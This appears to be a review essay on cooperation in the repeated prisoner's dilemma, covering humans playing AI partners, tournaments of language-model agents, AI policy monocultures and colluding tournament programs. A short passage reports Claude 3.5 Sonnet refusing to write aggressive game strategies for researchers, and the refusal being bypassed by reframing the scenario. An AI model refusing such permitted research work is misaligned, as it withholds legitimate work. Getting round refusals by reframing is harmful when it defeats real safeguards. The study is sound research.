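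Almost a quarter of the population always defected at b/c = 4, although they earned much less than they could have. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that always defecting is the best reply for someone who believes that everyone else does the same. About 16 per cent of participants in this treatment defected in more than 85 per cent of their rounds, so they had little chance to find out that cooperating would have earned them more.

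### When the partner is a machine

These scores would apply to a machine only if people treated it as they treat one another. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that people cooperate in repeated games mainly for strategic reasons, and they find no robust link between cooperation and altruism. If so, people should cooperate with any partner that reciprocates, including a machine.

Results from one-shot games are less encouraging. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that Karpus and colleagues (2021) found that people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it. In a one-shot game, however, the machine has no later round in which to retaliate.

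Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Crandall and colleagues (2018) in which an algorithm's pre-programmed messages to people roughly doubled mutual cooperation, bringing it close to the level between two people. They also cite evidence from Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) of a trade-off between efficiency and openness about using an algorithm, and several later experiments in which people cooperated less if they knew their partner was an AI.

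In Anwar and Georgalos's own experiment, 234 participants at two British laboratories each played seven repeated games, with δ = 0.8, T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. Three groups played with a language model, the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. One of these groups had no chat, one could chat with the model before each game, and one could chat with it before every round. A fourth group played with other people and could chat before every round. All participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI, so the experiment does not test the effect of disclosure.

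Participants cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds without chat, 84 per cent when they could chat before each game and 85 per cent when they could chat before every round. Both players cooperated in 83 per cent of rounds when people chatted with the AI throughout, compared with 69 per cent when they chatted with another person. Part of that difference comes from the AI's own cooperation, since participants themselves cooperated only about 8 percentage points more with the AI. This smaller difference was of borderline statistical significance and was no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three games. People therefore cooperated with the AI at least as much as with one another when they could talk. The experiment did not include people playing each other without chat, so it cannot show whether the same is true when they can't talk.

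Defecting against this AI was usually a mistake. It opened with cooperation in at least 90 per cent of games, and without chat its play most resembled TFT. Against TFT, a participant would expect 105 points a game by always defecting and 150 by always cooperating. Participants partly learned this, as joint cooperation without chat rose from 34 per cent in the first three games of the session to 52 per cent in the last three. When cooperation broke down in these games, the human had almost always defected first. The AI then retaliated for longer than people did, often until the game ended.

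### Whether people's rules hold still

The estimated rules changed more than the cooperation rates did.

| Partner and chat | ALLD | ALLC | TFT | Grim | WSLS | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, none | 40% | 6% | 9% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| AI, before each game | 2% | 14% | 8% | 56% | 12% | 8% |
| AI, before every round | 6% | 40% | 0% | 12% | 21% | 21% |
| Person, before every round | 5% | 15% | 40% | 28% | 8% | 5% |

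T2 answers a defection with two rounds of defection and then cooperates again. With chat before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common rule against a person. Against the AI, tit-for-tat disappeared and unconditional cooperation was the most common rule.

If these shares are right, people who talk to a machine throughout a game do little to deter it from exploiting them. Without mistakes, a machine using TFT would average about 145 points a game against the people in the third row, and one that always defected would average about 148. Against the people in the last row, TFT would average about 146 and constant defection about 119. The machine's best rule would depend on whether people treated it as a machine.

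But this calculation relies on the least certain part of the estimates. Only rounds that follow a defection can show whether a player punishes it, and these made up 16 per cent of the total when people chatted with the AI throughout, compared with 28 per cent when they chatted with a person. The estimated 40 per cent share for ALLC has a standard error of 12 percentage points and does not differ significantly, at the 5 per cent level, from the share among people playing each other. Anwar and Georgalos present the estimates as a description of observed play, not as evidence of what people would do after other histories. People who had no reason to punish a cooperative AI might well have punished one that kept defecting.

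Playing with machines may also change how people treat one another. Anwar and Georgalos cite Harrell and Traeger (2025), who found that people's behaviour with bots carried over to later interactions with other people. The pooled laboratory data suggest roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose people open with cooperation half the time, and machines that always do so replace half of their partners. The chance that a person's last partner opened with cooperation then rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If people respond to machines as they do to other people, the 12-point effect of a cooperative partner would raise their own rate of opening with cooperation by about 3 points. Machines that always opened with defection would lower it by the same amount.

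## Language-model agents in changing tournaments

A language model can play the repeated prisoner's dilemma by choosing each move after reading the history, or it can write a strategy in advance that plays without the model's further input. In both cases, researchers can change the length of the game, the error rate or the opponents while keeping the model the same.

### Shorter games among classic rules

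In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put models from Google and OpenAI into a population with ten classic rules, including TFT, Grim, WSLS and a GTFT that forgave one defection in ten. The population had 24 agents, two of each kind, and each agent played every other with Axelrod's payoffs. Between generations, each kind's numbers changed in proportion to the square of its score relative to the average, so a kind that scored 1.5 times the average would multiply its numbers by 2.25. The table shows the results over five generations with Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini.

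| Chance of ending after each round | Average rounds | Gemini's cooperation | OpenAI's cooperation | Gemini agents at the end | OpenAI agents at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10 | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 4 | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

When the chance of ending is 10 or 25 per cent, δ is 0.9 or 0.75, which is above the 2/3 that TFT needs with these payoffs. When it is 75 per cent, δ is 0.25, and no rule that opens with cooperation can be stable. Gemini's switch to defection therefore agrees with the theory. OpenAI's model kept opening with cooperation, and its agents had disappeared by the third generation. The only survivors were Gemini's agents and suspicious TFT, which also defects first.

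OpenAI's rise to 96 per cent may reflect how short the matches were rather than a more cooperative model. Three quarters of them ended after one round, so most of its moves were opening moves, made before it had any defection to retaliate against. Gemini's fall is clearer evidence of a change, because Gemini stopped cooperating even on the opening move.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so luck could have affected the details. For example, TFT and Gradual, a rule that punishes each new defection for longer than the last, both start by cooperating and hardly differ in one-round matches, yet Gradual disappeared after one generation and TFT after two. The language models were also small, and their developers have since released several newer generations of models.

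When games had a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, the population did not change in five generations. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that games of this length favour stability, but rounding offers a simpler explanation. The simulation rounded the number of agents of each kind to a whole number, so a kind with two agents could gain a third only if it scored about 12 per cent above average, and could lose one only if it scored about 13 per cent below. Smaller differences had no effect, even if they persisted over generations.

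The models also had to explain each move. In the shortest games, 146 of 148 sampled explanations from Gemini mentioned how long the match might last, compared with 3 of 10 from OpenAI's model. One explanation from OpenAI's model noted the 75 per cent chance of ending but gave building trust as the reason to cooperate. The explanations fit the moves, but ten is a very small sample, and a written explanation may not describe what produced the move.

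### How opponents change a model's apparent strategy

Payne and Alloui-Cros also measured how often each model cooperated after each outcome of the last round, which gives the four numbers that define a memory-one rule. The table compares two tournaments in which a match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. The second tournament kept only two of the classic rules, a random player and a program that guesses its opponent's strategy, and added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to the other two models.

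| Model and opponents | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, mostly classic rules | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| OpenAI, mostly classic rules | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Gemini, mostly language models | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI, mostly language models | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Claude, mostly language models | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

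Among the classic rules, both models were closer to Grim (1, 0, 0, 0) than to TFT (1, 0, 1, 0). Neither resembled WSLS, which always cooperates after mutual defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these numbers strategic fingerprints, but OpenAI's model forgave a defection three times as often when most of its opponents were language models. The models could see up to 20 earlier moves, so the averages also depend on what each opponent had done before. In this tournament, Gemini went from four of the 20 agents to six, Claude from four to five, and OpenAI's model from four to three.

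The same models cooperated much less in a different tournament. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29 per cent, compared with 88 and 85 per cent in Payne and Alloui-Cros's games of about the same length. Affonso's games had a known final round, neutral labels such as J and F for the choices, and different opponents. Because these differences occurred together, the comparison leaves it unclear which mattered most.

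In earlier tournaments, OpenAI's models were trusting and Google's were ruthless, but the developers' newer models did not keep to that pattern either. Among OpenAI's smallest models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

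Models with similar overall cooperation rates behaved differently in the tenth round, which they knew was the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that the model may simply not apply backward induction here.

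*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the continuation probability, δ, more finely in a repeated trust game. It reports that most models earned the most per round at a δ of about 0.925, or 13 rounds on average. Longer games helped some models and hurt others, and the models' ranking changed noticeably with δ. In theory, a higher δ makes retaliation a stronger threat, but it does not guarantee that a particular pair of players will do better.

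In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) tested models against 240 classic strategies, in games that lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. The models scored about as well as the best of those strategies. In another test, the opponent switched strategy partway through. According to a table in the paper, the model adjusted in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, but elsewhere the paper describes the models as slower than people. Because of this contradiction, and because there were only ten human participants, the test does not establish whether models or people adapt faster.

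### Strategies written in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked models to write complete strategies because earlier work had found them unreliable at choosing individual moves. Some had not even noticed that an opponent was copying them. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language, and ChatGPT-4o turned them all into Python.

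The programs then competed in a Moran process with twelve agents. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and in each match used a randomly chosen strategy with that attitude. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. The process ran without mutation until all twelve agents had the same attitude. If scores made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population.

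Most cooperative and neutral strategies opened with cooperation and then played much like TFT. When runs started with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents, aggressive agents took over in 14 per cent of runs for ChatGPT-4o and 4 per cent for Claude, well below their 33 per cent share of the starting population. When eight of the twelve agents were aggressive at the start, they took over in 66 per cent of runs for ChatGPT-4o and 36 per cent for Claude.

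The payoffs explain the result for ChatGPT-4o. Its aggressive strategies earned 1.81 points a round against one another, while its cooperative strategies earned 1.55 against them. The cooperative strategies did better against non-aggressive partners. With eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral, these advantages cancel out, and aggressive and cooperative agents both average 1.94 points. Selection therefore favours neither at the start, and aggression took over almost exactly as often as expected from its 67 per cent starting share.

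### Noise and an aggressive majority

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table shows how often aggression took over when the models received the default prompt, which describes the game directly and asks for a strategy with a given attitude.

| Aggressive agents at the start | Error rate | Starting share | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Mini |
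|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | none | 33% | 2% | 2% | 14% | 2% |
| 4 of 12 | 10% | 33% | 24% | 20% | 31% | 14% |
| 8 of 12 | none | 67% | 12% | 24% | 36% | 22% |
| 8 of 12 | 10% | 67% | 60% | 61% | 63% | 52% |

Without noise, Claude's aggressive strategies do badly even when they are the majority. They never cooperate with one another, so they earn only 1 point a round when they meet, while cooperative strategies earn 1.89 against them. In the population with eight aggressive agents, an aggressive agent averages 1.32 points and a cooperative one 2.19. A cooperative minority can therefore grow without first reaching a threshold, as TFT players among defectors must.

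With noise and an aggressive majority, aggression took over in 60 per cent of Claude's runs. This is below the starting share of 67 per cent, so selection still worked slightly against aggression. Noise mainly reduced the advantage of cooperating, as Willis and colleagues' results for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet show. With a 10 per cent error rate, its cooperative strategies earned 2.07 points a round against one another, down from 2.99 without noise and less than the 2.25 that two TFT players earn in very long games with mistakes. Its aggressive strategies earned about 1.5 against one another with or without noise. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise also helps aggressive strategies by making a deliberate defection look like an accident.

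The prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was prompted to criticise and rewrite its strategies, aggressive takeovers rose from 2 to 23 per cent in balanced populations without noise, and from 12 to 59 per cent with an aggressive majority. The revised aggressive strategies earned 2.43 points a round from one another instead of 1, so much of their improvement came from cooperating more. More takeovers by "aggressive" agents therefore need not mean an equally large increase in defection.

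With 500 runs in each condition, the takeover rates for one set of 75 strategies have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Zúñiga Bolívar did not have the same model write another 75, so the runs do not show how much the rates would change with a different set. Each developer's own model also converted that developer's strategies into code, so the differences between models may partly reflect how the models coded the strategies.

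*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026), a follow-up, removed the second problem by using GPT-5.4 Mini to convert every strategy into code. It tested four Chinese models. In balanced populations with the default prompt and no noise, aggressive takeovers ranged from 1 per cent for Qwen3-Max to 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cooperation was the most common outcome in six of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, but in nine with a different converter. The choice of converter can therefore change which attitude appears to do best.

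Across the eight models in Zúñiga Bolívar's two experiments, aggressive strategies succeeded more often when they sometimes cooperated with one another. They cooperated with one another on 41 per cent of moves for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 28 per cent for GLM-5.1 and 12 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the other five models, they did so on fewer than 10 per cent of moves and took over in 2 per cent of runs or fewer. Like TFT players, these agents gain more from becoming common if they can cooperate with one another.

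### Larger groups and newer models

Some of the researchers who developed the original method found much worse outcomes in another experiment. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models write "collective" and "exploitative" strategies for three group games. They simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, who tended to copy more successful users and sometimes switched at random. The table gives the most common winners in 100 simulations. Welfare is the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the population achieved.

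| Game | Group size | Most common winner | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (100 runs) | 20% |
| Public goods | 64 | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (100) | 12% |
| Collective risk | 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, exploitative (50 each) | 52% |
| Collective risk | 64 | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (100) | 20% |
| Shared resource | 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, collective (91) | 73% |
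| Shared resource | 64 | Claude Haiku 4.5, exploitative (98) | 5% |

In the public goods game, each player can keep one point or contribute it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally, so a contributor gets back 0.5 points from their own contribution in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Retaliation is also less precise than in a pair, because a player who stops contributing hurts everyone else, including those who still contribute. Strategies that almost always defect can therefore succeed in large groups even though retaliation defeats them in two-player games.

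Cooperation won only in small groups sharing a resource, such as a fishery, that runs out if everyone defects for a single round. With four players, some groups happen to contain only cooperators, and they earn so much more than other groups that many users copy them. Groups of 64 are almost never this uniform in a mixed population.

Zúñiga Bolívar describes these results as in apparent tension with the success of cooperative strategies in the twelve-agent experiments, and leaves open whether population size or the method of selection explains it. Other differences between the experiments could matter more. The twelve-agent experiments use pairs that play 1,000 rounds, while the larger simulation uses groups that play a known 20 rounds. Users in the larger simulation can also switch between models as well as attitudes, and new variants keep appearing. Poor outcomes in its large groups are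 therefore compatible with good outcomes in pairs.

According to the February 2026 abstract, newer models also tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. This may be partly because newer models follow the instruction more closely. The exploitative strategies that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote defected consistently, while Mistral 7B, an older and smaller model, wrote almost the same strategies whichever attitude the prompt requested. If every user asks for exploitation, a model that barely responds to the request can produce a better outcome for the group. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of a model's age, because its six models also differ in size and in whether they reason before answering.

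### What the prompts leave uncertain

All the prisoner's dilemma experiments above use Axelrod's payoffs, which textbooks and papers have analysed for decades. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that an uncertain ending and unfamiliar opponents make memorised answers less useful. But the advice to cooperate in long games and defect in very short ones is also well known, so Gemini could have applied it without working it out during the tournament.

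Hiding the name of the game only partly solves this. Affonso's neutral labels left the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 unchanged. Willis and colleagues also disguised the game as a trade negotiation or similar situation, but both models still appeared to recognise it and wrote strategies based on game theory. The disguise also affected what the models were willing to do. In a draft scenario about academics sharing their findings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy, and changing the setting to commercial engineering resolved the problem.

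The prompts also supply facts that an agent outside the laboratory would have to find out. Payne and Alloui-Cros instructed the models to maximise their total score, and told them the payoffs and the exact chance of another round to test how they would use the information. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (November 2026), players can send each other a message every round, and the prompt includes the payoffs, a 70 per cent chance of continuing, and a warning that players occasionally make a move they did not intend. An agent buying supplies for a company might not know whether it will deal with the seller again, what the seller gains from a late delivery, or whether the delay was an accident.

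An agent's strategy can also depend on how a user words the instructions. Willis and colleagues left words such as "exploitative" undefined because people often give agents only general instructions. In their larger study, rewording the request for a public goods strategy noticeably changed how DeepSeek R1's strategies behaved but had less effect on most of the other models. An agent's behaviour in a tournament is therefore weak evidence of what it will do for a user who phrases the goal differently.

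Changing the payoffs would help show whether a model can adapt to a new game or only knows the standard prisoner's dilemma. For example, if T + S is greater than 2R, a model that follows the usual advice to keep cooperating will earn less than it could by taking turns defecting with its partner.

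## When most players are copies of one AI policy

A rule normally becomes common by spreading from one player to the next, and in Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations this continued until every agent had the same attitude. An AI developer can instead give one policy to all its agents at once. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), agents that deal with each other already commonly run on the same family of models, partly because users choose from the same few leading ones. When most players share a policy, its score depends heavily on how well it does against copies of itself.

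### How often copies meet

Let x be the share of a policy's encounters that are with its own copies. Then:

average score = x × (score against itself) + (1 − x) × (score against everyone else)

Suppose the other players are half TFT and half ALLD, in very long games with Axelrod's payoffs and a 1 per cent error rate. With the payoffs that Imhof and colleagues calculated, TFT earns 2.25 points a round from its copies and an average of 1.635 from the others. WSLS earns 2.95 from its copies but only 1.393 from the others, because defectors exploit it. WSLS is therefore the better policy to deploy when:

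0.70x > 0.2425(1 − x), so x > 0.26

| Share of encounters with copies | TFT | WSLS | GTFT, q = 1/3 | ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 1.39 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| 25% | 1.79 | 1.78 | 2.10 | 1.87 |
| 50% | 1.94 | 2.17 | 2.39 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 2.19 | 2.79 | 2.85 | 2.84 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 2.95 | 2.97 | 2.99 |

A developer who could also choose GTFT would prefer it to both TFT and WSLS at every share of copies. Above about 94 per cent, unconditional cooperation (ALLC) scores highest, because retaliation is of little use when almost every opponent is a copy.

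The 26 per cent threshold depends on the other players' strategies. If they all always defected, WSLS would overtake TFT only once copies made up 41 per cent of its encounters. If they all used TFT, any share of copies above zero would be enough.

A model's market share is only a rough guide to x. Kundu and colleagues note that two agents are exact copies only if they have the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Two users who give the same model different instructions may be running different policies. But agents from rival developers count as copies here if they both play TFT.

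### What can enter a monoculture

The next table shows what each policy scores when everyone uses it, and what a single ALLD or ALLC player would earn in that population.

| Policy everyone uses | Score | Lone ALLD player | Lone ALLC player |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2.25 | 1.07 | 2.96 |
| WSLS | 2.95 | 2.99 | 1.52 |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.36 | 2.97 |

When every player uses TFT, payoffs are low, but the population resists defectors, who score less than half as much as the TFT players. More forgiving players can still invade.

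Players in a WSLS monoculture score well, but with these payoffs defectors can invade it. The defectors' advantage is so small at first that, if shares change in proportion to scores, they would need well over a hundred generations to grow from 1 to 29 per cent of the population. The remaining WSLS players would score less than members of an undisturbed TFT monoculture only once defectors reached 29 per cent, so someone watching average scores might notice the problem late.

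GTFT scores well and keeps defectors out, but ALLC can still spread by chance. In an AI monoculture, a developer could push the policy in the same direction by adjusting it to do well against its own copies. Raising the probability of forgiveness from 1/3 to 1/2 increases GTFT's score against itself from 2.97 to 2.98. It also raises a defector's score against GTFT from 2.36 to 3.00, which is more than the copies score against one another. Tests in which the policy plays only itself would show the improvement but not the new weakness.

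### When copies make the same mistake

These scores assume that players make mistakes independently. Copies may make the same mistake at the same time, for instance if both misread the same ambiguous notice or rely on the same faulty tool. Suppose two copies have been cooperating and both defect by mistake in the third round.

| Policy | First copy's moves | Second copy's moves |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | C C **D** D D D D | C C **D** D D D D |
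| WSLS | C C **D** C C C C | C C **D** C C C C |

When two TFT copies defect by mistake in the same round, each answers the other's defection with another, so both earn 1 point a round until one slips again. If only one slips, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round. Two WSLS copies that slip together both receive the punishment payoff, change their move and cooperate again in the next round. Each loses 2 points from the shared slip, compared with an average loss of 2.5 points each when only one of them slips.

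The table compares average scores at an error rate of 1 per cent when slips are independent and when every slip affects both copies.

| Policy against itself | Independent slips | Shared slips |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.95 |
| WSLS | 2.95 | 2.98 |
| ALLC | 2.99 | 2.98 |

WSLS now does better than GTFT, whose copies may wait several rounds before both happen to forgive. If the GTFT copies also used the same random numbers, they would always forgive in the same round, but their average would be slightly lower still, at 2.94. In the earlier example, shared slips reduce the share of encounters that must be between copies for WSLS to overtake TFT from 26 to 20 per cent.

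TFT averages 2.00 only if every slip is shared. In a very long game, even a few independent slips would bring the average back to 2.25, because they move the pair between mutual defection and taking turns defecting.

### One exploit or one update for every copy

When most players are copies of one policy, a player who finds a way to exploit one copy can exploit them all. Players therefore have more reason to search for such a weakness than they would in a varied population, where learning to exploit one partner reveals little about the next.

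Suppose a player will meet 100 partners in error-free games of 200 rounds and thinks each has a 10 per cent chance of being ALLC and is otherwise Grim. Compared with cooperating throughout, defecting from the first round gains 400 points against ALLC and loses 396 against Grim. If the partners' rules are independent, testing one loses an average of 316 points, so the player should cooperate with all of them. If all 100 are copies of one policy, a single test reveals which rule they all follow. Testing one partner therefore has a 10 per cent chance of gaining 40,000 points across all the games and a 90 per cent chance of losing 396, for an average gain of about 3,640. The expected number of ALLC partners is ten in both cases.

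Using models from different developers may not remove this risk. Kundu and colleagues cite evidence that models from different companies are vulnerable to similar adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave.

An update also reaches every copy at once, so a population can change from one rule to another without passing through every mixture of the two, as it would in a Moran process. With Axelrod's payoffs and a 1 per cent error rate, GTFT outscores ALLD only once it makes up about 36 per cent of a population of the two. A lone GTFT player would do badly among defectors, but if an update switched 40 per cent of them to GTFT, GTFT would outscore ALLD immediately.

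Developers often try an update on a few users first. Such a pilot can mislead them when copies of the policy meet one another. The table shows what happens if 1 per cent of players receive the new policy and everyone mixes at random.

| Update | Old policy during the pilot | New policy during the pilot | Everyone after the full update |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT to WSLS | 2.25 | 2.26 | 2.95 |
| WSLS to ALLD | 2.93 | 2.97 | 1.03 |
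| GTFT to ALLC | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.99 |

In the first pilot, the update shows almost no benefit, although a full update would raise everyone's score by 0.70. In the second, the update looks beneficial, but a full update would cut everyone's score by nearly two thirds. In the third, the new policy looks harmless, but if a defector arrives, it earns 4.94 points a round instead of 2.36. To predict the effect of a full update, a developer would also have to test the new policy against itself and against likely exploiters.

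### Southampton's team of programs

Copies of a policy can help one another more if they can recognise each other. In 2004, a tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's allowed researchers to enter several programs each. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its team had won with programs that could recognise one another and collude, even when errors altered some moves.

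*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains how the team's programs worked. Each opened with a fixed sequence of moves, or code word, whatever its opponent did. Two ordinary members that recognised each other cooperated for the rest of the game. If an ordinary member recognised a team leader, it kept cooperating while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round. Ordinary members always defected against outsiders, which held down the scores of the leader's rivals. The winning leader played TFT against outsiders.

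Noise could garble the code word. At the 10 per cent error rate the team used in its experiments, a sequence of 15 moves has a 21 per cent chance of containing no errors. For the 2005 competition, the team used an error-correcting code that keeps a 15-move word recognisable with up to three wrong moves, which raises the chance of identifying it to 94 per cent.

Sources disagree about the size of Southampton's 2004 team. Grossman's *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (2004) reported 60 Southampton programs among 223 entries, and Glynatsi and Knight's *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (2020) repeats that figure. But Rogers and colleagues, who entered the programs, describe four teams of 28, or 112 in all. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also count 112, although as rival entrants they were not sure that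 all 112 colluded as one group. The larger figure is more likely to be right, which would mean Southampton supplied just over half the entries.

In the noise-free tournament, Southampton's programs took the first three places, and the winner scored 117,057 points. Grim, which stops cooperating after an opponent's first defection, came fourth with 100,611. Slany and Kienreich attribute Grim's high place to the Southampton team, whose many programs defected against outsiders, because Grim loses little to such opponents.

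The team did not need to enter so many programs. Grossman reports the team's estimate that about 20 would have been enough. In Rogers and colleagues' experiments with noise, a leader and four ordinary members played against 18 other programs, and one of the five won 96 per cent of the tournaments. The leader averaged 2.57 points a round, the ordinary members 2.29, the best outsider 2.22 and TFT 2.10. The ordinary members sacrificed points to the leader but still averaged more than any outsider, because they could cooperate with one another despite the noise. Without noise, outsiders can keep up cooperation through reciprocity, and members that make this sacrifice generally finish near the bottom.

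A leader's score depends on how many followers the organisers admit. Over 200 rounds, each extra follower gives its leader about 1,000 points. Slany and Kienreich submitted a team of more than 10,000 programs, but the organisers admitted only one. They calculate that with 100 more followers their leader would have beaten Southampton's by 43 per cent.

Glynatsi and Knight quote the objection that the Southampton entry broke the spirit of a game in which the prisoners cannot communicate. Graham Kendall, who organised the tournament, told Grossman that the rules did not forbid it and that preventing collusion would be impossible. Slany and Kienreich prove that no general method can decide whether a set of programs is colluding. They also describe a 2005 contest for individual entries in which two weak programs began cooperating unconditionally with the eventual winner after its opening moves.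 They concluded that this was most likely an accident, although it looked like a prearranged signal.

An outsider could also exploit recognition by learning the leader's code word, which would make every ordinary member cooperate while the outsider defected. Rogers and colleagues reduced this risk by giving leaders and members different code words, and they relied on each pair of programs meeting only once. An outsider dealing with thousands of deployed copies would have many more chances to learn the signal.

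### Uniform and varied policies

The main advantage of a uniform policy is that partners need to learn it only once. Axelrod thought TFT benefited from being easy to recognise, and a widely used AI policy could benefit in the same way. Copies can also coordinate without discussion. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested pairs of agents running on the same model and found that they tended to settle on the same action, which raised their joint payoff in games that reward matching choices.

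The same tendency hurt them in games where the two players have to act differently, such as when one must give way to the other. It would also hurt them in a repeated game where T + S exceeds 2R, so that the players do best by taking turns. Two copies of a rule that never randomises will make the same move in every round if neither slips, so they can't start alternating without different roles, a random choice or some other way to tell themselves apart.

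Uniformity also makes it less useful to ask several agents for their judgement. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had agents bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. The errors of agents running on the same model had a correlation ρ of 0.70. The number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth is:

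N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten agents this gives 1.4, and adding more agents cannot raise it above 1/0.70, or 1.43. A market of ten agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single agent 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The correlation between different model families was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 forecasters. Most of these models were small, and models trained on similar text may make the same errors on questions about misconceptions. Still, if ten copies had to judge whether a partner's defection was deliberate, their agreement might be little more informative than one copy's judgment.

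Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Users who all choose the best available model may therefore get less variety than the number of suppliers suggests.

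Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how such results should be read. Two models may fail together because a question is hard. When they allowed for differences in difficulty, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they also found that this adjustment can hide real similarity, because a question looks hard when all the models in a comparison share the weakness it exposes. They could not tell from their data which explanation was right. Agents that fail at the same moment do the same damage either way, but adding a different model will help only if the cause is a weakness that the new model doesn't share.

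Monoculture can also benefit some people and harm others. Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg, who argue that job applicants may gain on average when employers use the same screening model, because those who receive offers have more to choose from. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reports that the same researchers also found that shared models make outcomes more variable for high-risk individuals. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if each employer had ranked applicants at random. Some of this exclusion may reflect differences in how well applicants suited the job, which a random ranking ignores.

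In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a little variety can correct a monoculture's weakness with little loss of points. Having 3 per cent of players use TFT protects a WSLS population from a lone defector, and would lower each WSLS player's score by only about 0.02 points a round. The TFT players would bear most of the loss, earning only 2.25 points a round while nearly everyone around them earned 2.93. Users free to choose would abandon TFT, so a developer who wanted this protection would have to assign TFT to some users or compensate those who used it.

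### Expecting a copy to make the same choice

In all these calculations, meeting many copies matters because of how the policy plays against itself. In a population of ALLD players, everyone is a copy, yet each earns only 1.03 points a round. A developer can raise this score by changing the policy, because the change directly affects how both players act in every encounter.

In a single game against a copy, an agent may expect the copy to reason as it does and reach the same decision. If it were sure of this, it would expect 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because the agent's choice is evidence of what the copy will choose. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's, and defecting earns more whatever the copy does. The case for reciprocity doesn't depend on this dispute,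 since a TFT player cooperates to influence its partner's later moves.

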